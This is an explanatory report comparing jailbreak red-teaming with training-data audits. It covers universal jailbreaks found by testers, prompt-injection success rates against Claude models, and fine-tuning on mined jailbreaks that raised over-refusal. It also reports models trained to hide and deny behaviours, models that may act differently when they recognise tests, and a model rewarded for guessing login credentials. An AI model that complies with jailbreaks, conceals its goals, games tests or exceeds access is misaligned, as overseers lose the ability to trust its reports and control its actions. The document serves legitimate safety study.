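The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's testers found a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards they tested. They therefore compare systems by how much expert time it took to find one. For requests about biological misuse, the testers needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system, using a weakness that was already public. For another, released six months later, they needed over seven hours and a new jailbreak. Search time can distinguish between systems that can all be jailbroken, though it also depends on the testers' skill and luck.

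The improvement was uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, said that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. More capable models were not noticeably more resistant. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much developers invest in defences.

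Testers were still jailbreaking new systems in 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Three outside organisations tested Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, with the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Tester | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
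| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 manual and automated prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacker in chat, 200 requests for information | Useful answers to two requests, both with legitimate uses too |

Trajectory Labs also reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows individually. In four of the ten, the testers eventually obtained a working exploit with help from a second, weaker model. These count as jailbreaks only if the definition covers the whole project rather than single requests. They would also be hard to trace to training data, because each answer was acceptable on its own and an audit of single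 examples would flag nothing.

These results describe a product with several layers of defence, of which the trained model is only one. In Fable 5.1, a probe monitors the model's activations and passes suspicious conversations to a separate classifier, which can block them. Without these safeguards, the model responded harmfully to 5.33% of plainly harmful requests when Anthropic used no system prompt, and to 0.47% when it used the system prompt from its consumer app. This reduction required no change to the training data, and refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.34%.

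Automated tests produce broadly similar results. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers four families of attack on 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models rechecking every apparent success. It reports that both models resisted most attacks, and that most of the successful ones were attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the increase to new training techniques. OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of red-teaming no longer work. A model could pass that check by learning to recognise the old attacks, so the company's new rounds of automated red-teaming are a more demanding test.

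### Why a failed search does not rule out a jailbreak

If testers draw *n* prompts at random from a large collection and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the success rate across the collection is below about 3/*n*. For 6,700 prompts, that limit is about 0.045%, or 450 successes per million prompts. The limit applies only to prompts drawn at random from that collection, and real attackers look for kinds of prompts that the testers missed. One success may be enough for them because they can reuse and share the successful prompt.

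Anthropic's results with two versions of Gray Swan's automated attacker show how much the measured success rate depends on the attacker. The tests were of prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, but the measurement problem is the same. Each version made 200 attempts on each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the share that succeeded against models that reasoned before answering and ran without the optional detectors for injected instructions.

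| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much less robust against the stronger one. Gray Swan optimised both attackers on the test scenarios, and Anthropic considers the stronger one a stress test rather than a realistic threat. Even so, the results against the earlier attacker did not predict the results against the stronger one.

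The 56.9% figure for Fable 5.1 is also misleading because the product usually passes requests flagged by the model's safeguards to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. An auditor who attributed the figure to Fable 5.1 would search the wrong model's training data.

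Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that finding no failures is therefore no longer strong evidence of robustness. The problem is probably smaller for jailbreaks than for other misbehaviour, because a real attacker's prompt can look exactly like a tester's, and a model that refuses one would tend to refuse the other.

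Anthropic is similarly cautious about its own tests. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic still thinks someone will probably find one.

### When discovered failures become training data

A successful jailbreak gives a developer an example of what the safety data lacks, which attribution cannot provide. The obvious fix is to pair the jailbreak with a safe response and train the model on the pair. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested this on two Llama 3 chat models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

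They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, sampled 64 responses to each, and had three classifiers vote on whether each response was harmful. The 8-billion-parameter model gave no harmful responses to 2,607 of the prompts and only harmful responses to five. It gave both harmful and safe responses to the other 2,388, so each of those prompts already had a safe response to train on. Using the model's own responses also avoids introducing another model's response patterns, a problem Google DeepMind had when it substituted Gemini's refusals.

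Gupta and colleagues ranked these prompts by how often they produced harmful responses, then fine-tuned the model on the hardest half. For comparison, they trained other copies on a random half or on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. In two further versions, they alternated the harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that were worded like jailbreaks and paired with helpful answers. The table shows the results on WildJailbreak's test prompts. "Attacks" is the attack success rate, and "refusals" is the share of harmless jailbreak-like prompts that the model refused.

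| Added training data | 8B attacks | 8B refusals | 3B attacks | 3B refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and harmless counterparts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and harmless counterparts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

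Training only on harmful prompts nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the models learned to refuse almost anything worded like a jailbreak, even when it was harmless. Across this test and a second one, refusals of these harmless prompts rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests also rose, from about 5% to 32–55%. Training on ordinary prompts had a much smaller effect, so the cause was the harmful prompts and their responses rather than fine-tuning in general.

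Adding the harmless counterparts reduced refusals of harmless jailbreak-like prompts to 30–51% in the larger model and 52–72% in the smaller one, while attack success on WildJailbreak rose by two to six percentage points. Every mixed version still refused more of these harmless prompts than the original model did.

The safety gain from the mixed data was also less general than the table suggests. On jailbreaks from WildGuardMix, the original 8-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 3.2%. The mixed versions scored 2.9% with the hardest half and 4.4% with the random half, so neither was clearly safer than the original. A copy trained for as long on ordinary harmless prompts scored 5.0%, which suggests that the extra fine-tuning weakened refusal and the safety examples partly offset this.

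*WildTeaming at Scale* reported much less over-refusal after similar mixed training, but it trained a base model on far more examples, whereas Gupta and colleagues trained a finished chat model on about 1,200 of each kind. More harmless examples might therefore improve the trade-off, though the studies also differ in their models and tests.

In the mixed versions, choosing the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half lowered attack success rates by about three points but raised refusals of harmless jailbreak-like prompts by 11 to 19 points, so it shifted the trade-off without improving it. Gupta and colleagues list a single random seed, so the three-point difference could be due to chance, although it appeared in both models.

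To test a repair of this kind fairly, a developer needs to set some discovered jailbreaks aside before training, preferably whole families of them.

### Red-teaming and data audits compared

Unlike a data audit, red-teaming only has to find a failure, not explain it. The table compares the typical strengths and requirements of the two methods.

| | Prompt-level red-teaming | Training-data audit |
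|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Can someone make this model comply, and how hard is it? | Which examples, or missing examples, made it comply? |
| Access needed | Ability to send prompts, though more access helps | The data, plus checkpoints and the means to retrain for a causal test |
| Cost | Expert time or automated queries, again for each new model | Low for reading a sample; $30 to $500 to score OLMo 2's preference data, plus retraining |
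| Speed | From minutes to several days of testing | Hours or days for scoring, then the time to retrain |
| False alarms | Judge errors and requests that are not really harmful | Harmless examples with high scores |
| Unknown failures | Can find surprising ones, but only where testers search | Can reveal bad examples before anyone sees a failure, but scores cannot reveal gaps |
| Proof of cause | Can show which part of a prompt matters, not which data | Possible by retraining, with random removal as a control |
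| Use in repair | Supplies examples to add and attacks to block | Identifies examples to delete, relabel or balance |

Red-teaming can test the whole product, including system prompts and classifiers that no data audit would cover. Developers can also act on its results immediately by using a classifier to block an attack. However, the model itself remains vulnerable, and a broader classifier also blocks more harmless requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed attacks.

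A false alarm usually takes less effort to resolve in red-teaming than in data auditing, because a person can read a response and decide whether it is harmful, as Anthropic did with the 11 candidate breaks. Confirming that a suspicious training example had any effect requires a new training run.

### A test of auditors with different tools

Researchers have compared auditing tools in games where the correct answer is known. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, making up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour each time.

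With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining or changing activations, which require more access to the model, helped on some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. One meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

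This experiment has limited bearing on jailbreaks. The agent had to discover what was wrong with a model, whereas someone tracing a jailbreak already has the harmful response and wants to know why the model gave it. Many of the planted behaviours also appeared in normal conversation, without an attack. None of the tools let the agent search the training data, so the experiment can't show how much that access would add.

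Two of the findings probably do carry over. Some tools produced accurate clues when tested alone but didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't separate useful clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. A ranked list of training examples could have the same problem. How hard the behaviour was to find also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations. This is another reason to be cautious about methods that have only been shown to find planted faults.

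### Who can inspect the data

With a fully open model such as OLMo 2, anyone can search the training data and check an auditor's work. If a developer releases only the weights, people can attack the model and study its activations, but they can't search for the training examples behind a failure.

For the leading commercial models, usually only the developer can do a full audit. Anthropic gives an example from the reinforcement learning behind Fable 5.1. In some computer-use tasks, the model faced a login screen without the password, and training rewarded it for guessing. Staff noticed this during training and wrote a test with new tasks, in which the model tried to guess credentials every time. They then reviewed every computer-use environment, found that around half rewarded or allowed such shortcuts, and removed these from future training runs.

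This case shows that a data audit can go out of date. Anthropic had checked these environments with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the shortcuts. However, the case was not a jailbreak. The evidence about its cause is also incomplete, because all the other Claude models in the test guessed credentials too, and Anthropic doesn't report retraining the model without the faulty tasks.

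Outside testers can get considerable access to a commercial system, enough to help them find jailbreaks, without seeing its training data. For example, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could examine others separately.

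The public learns much less about training data. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5.1's data as a mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. An outsider can learn from descriptions this general what kinds of sources a developer used, but not whether thousands of preference pairs reward compliance with harmful requests or whether the safety data covers a particular language.

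A developer could close part of this gap without publishing everything. It could let an outside auditor search the safety and preference data under a confidentiality agreement, or run the auditor's attribution code on its own computers and return the results. Even this limited access would cover a stage of training at which refusal often weakens.

### Using the two in sequence

It makes sense to start with red-teaming, because most attribution methods need a failure to trace. A successful prompt is usually too complicated to be a good target by itself, so the auditor first has to vary one feature at a time, such as the subject, language or format, and measure how often each version succeeds. Xiao and Aranguri could trace the OLMo 2 weakness once they knew that adding a formatting instruction triggered it.

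Running the same prompts on earlier checkpoints shows which training stage introduced the weakness. If the model refused after SFT and complied after DPO, the auditor can begin with the preference data. *AI Integrity* (2026), which concerns hidden triggers rather than jailbreaks, recommends testing at every checkpoint and combining the tests with data audits. A developer who routinely tested every checkpoint could notice a loss of refusal while the stage responsible was still easy to repeat.

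The auditor then scores the data, edits the suspect examples and retrains, as Xiao and Aranguri did. To test whether the repair worked, the red team reruns the original jailbreaks, including some not used in the search. It also has to look for new jailbreaks, because models from different training runs can be vulnerable to different ones, and check the new model for over-refusal. If the search finds no suspicious examples, the training data may not cover prompts like the ones the red team discovered. Those prompts can then be added to the data, along with harmless counterparts.

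A data audit can also come first and guide the red-teaming. Goodfire's clusters pointed to preference pairs that rewarded compliance in fictional settings, which gave testers a specific kind of prompt to try. Counting the languages and phrasings missing from the safety data can also show testers what to try. If the model refuses harmful requests in those forms, its training has generalised beyond the examples and the gap may not need filling. If it complies, the developer has found a weakness without waiting for an attacker to find it.
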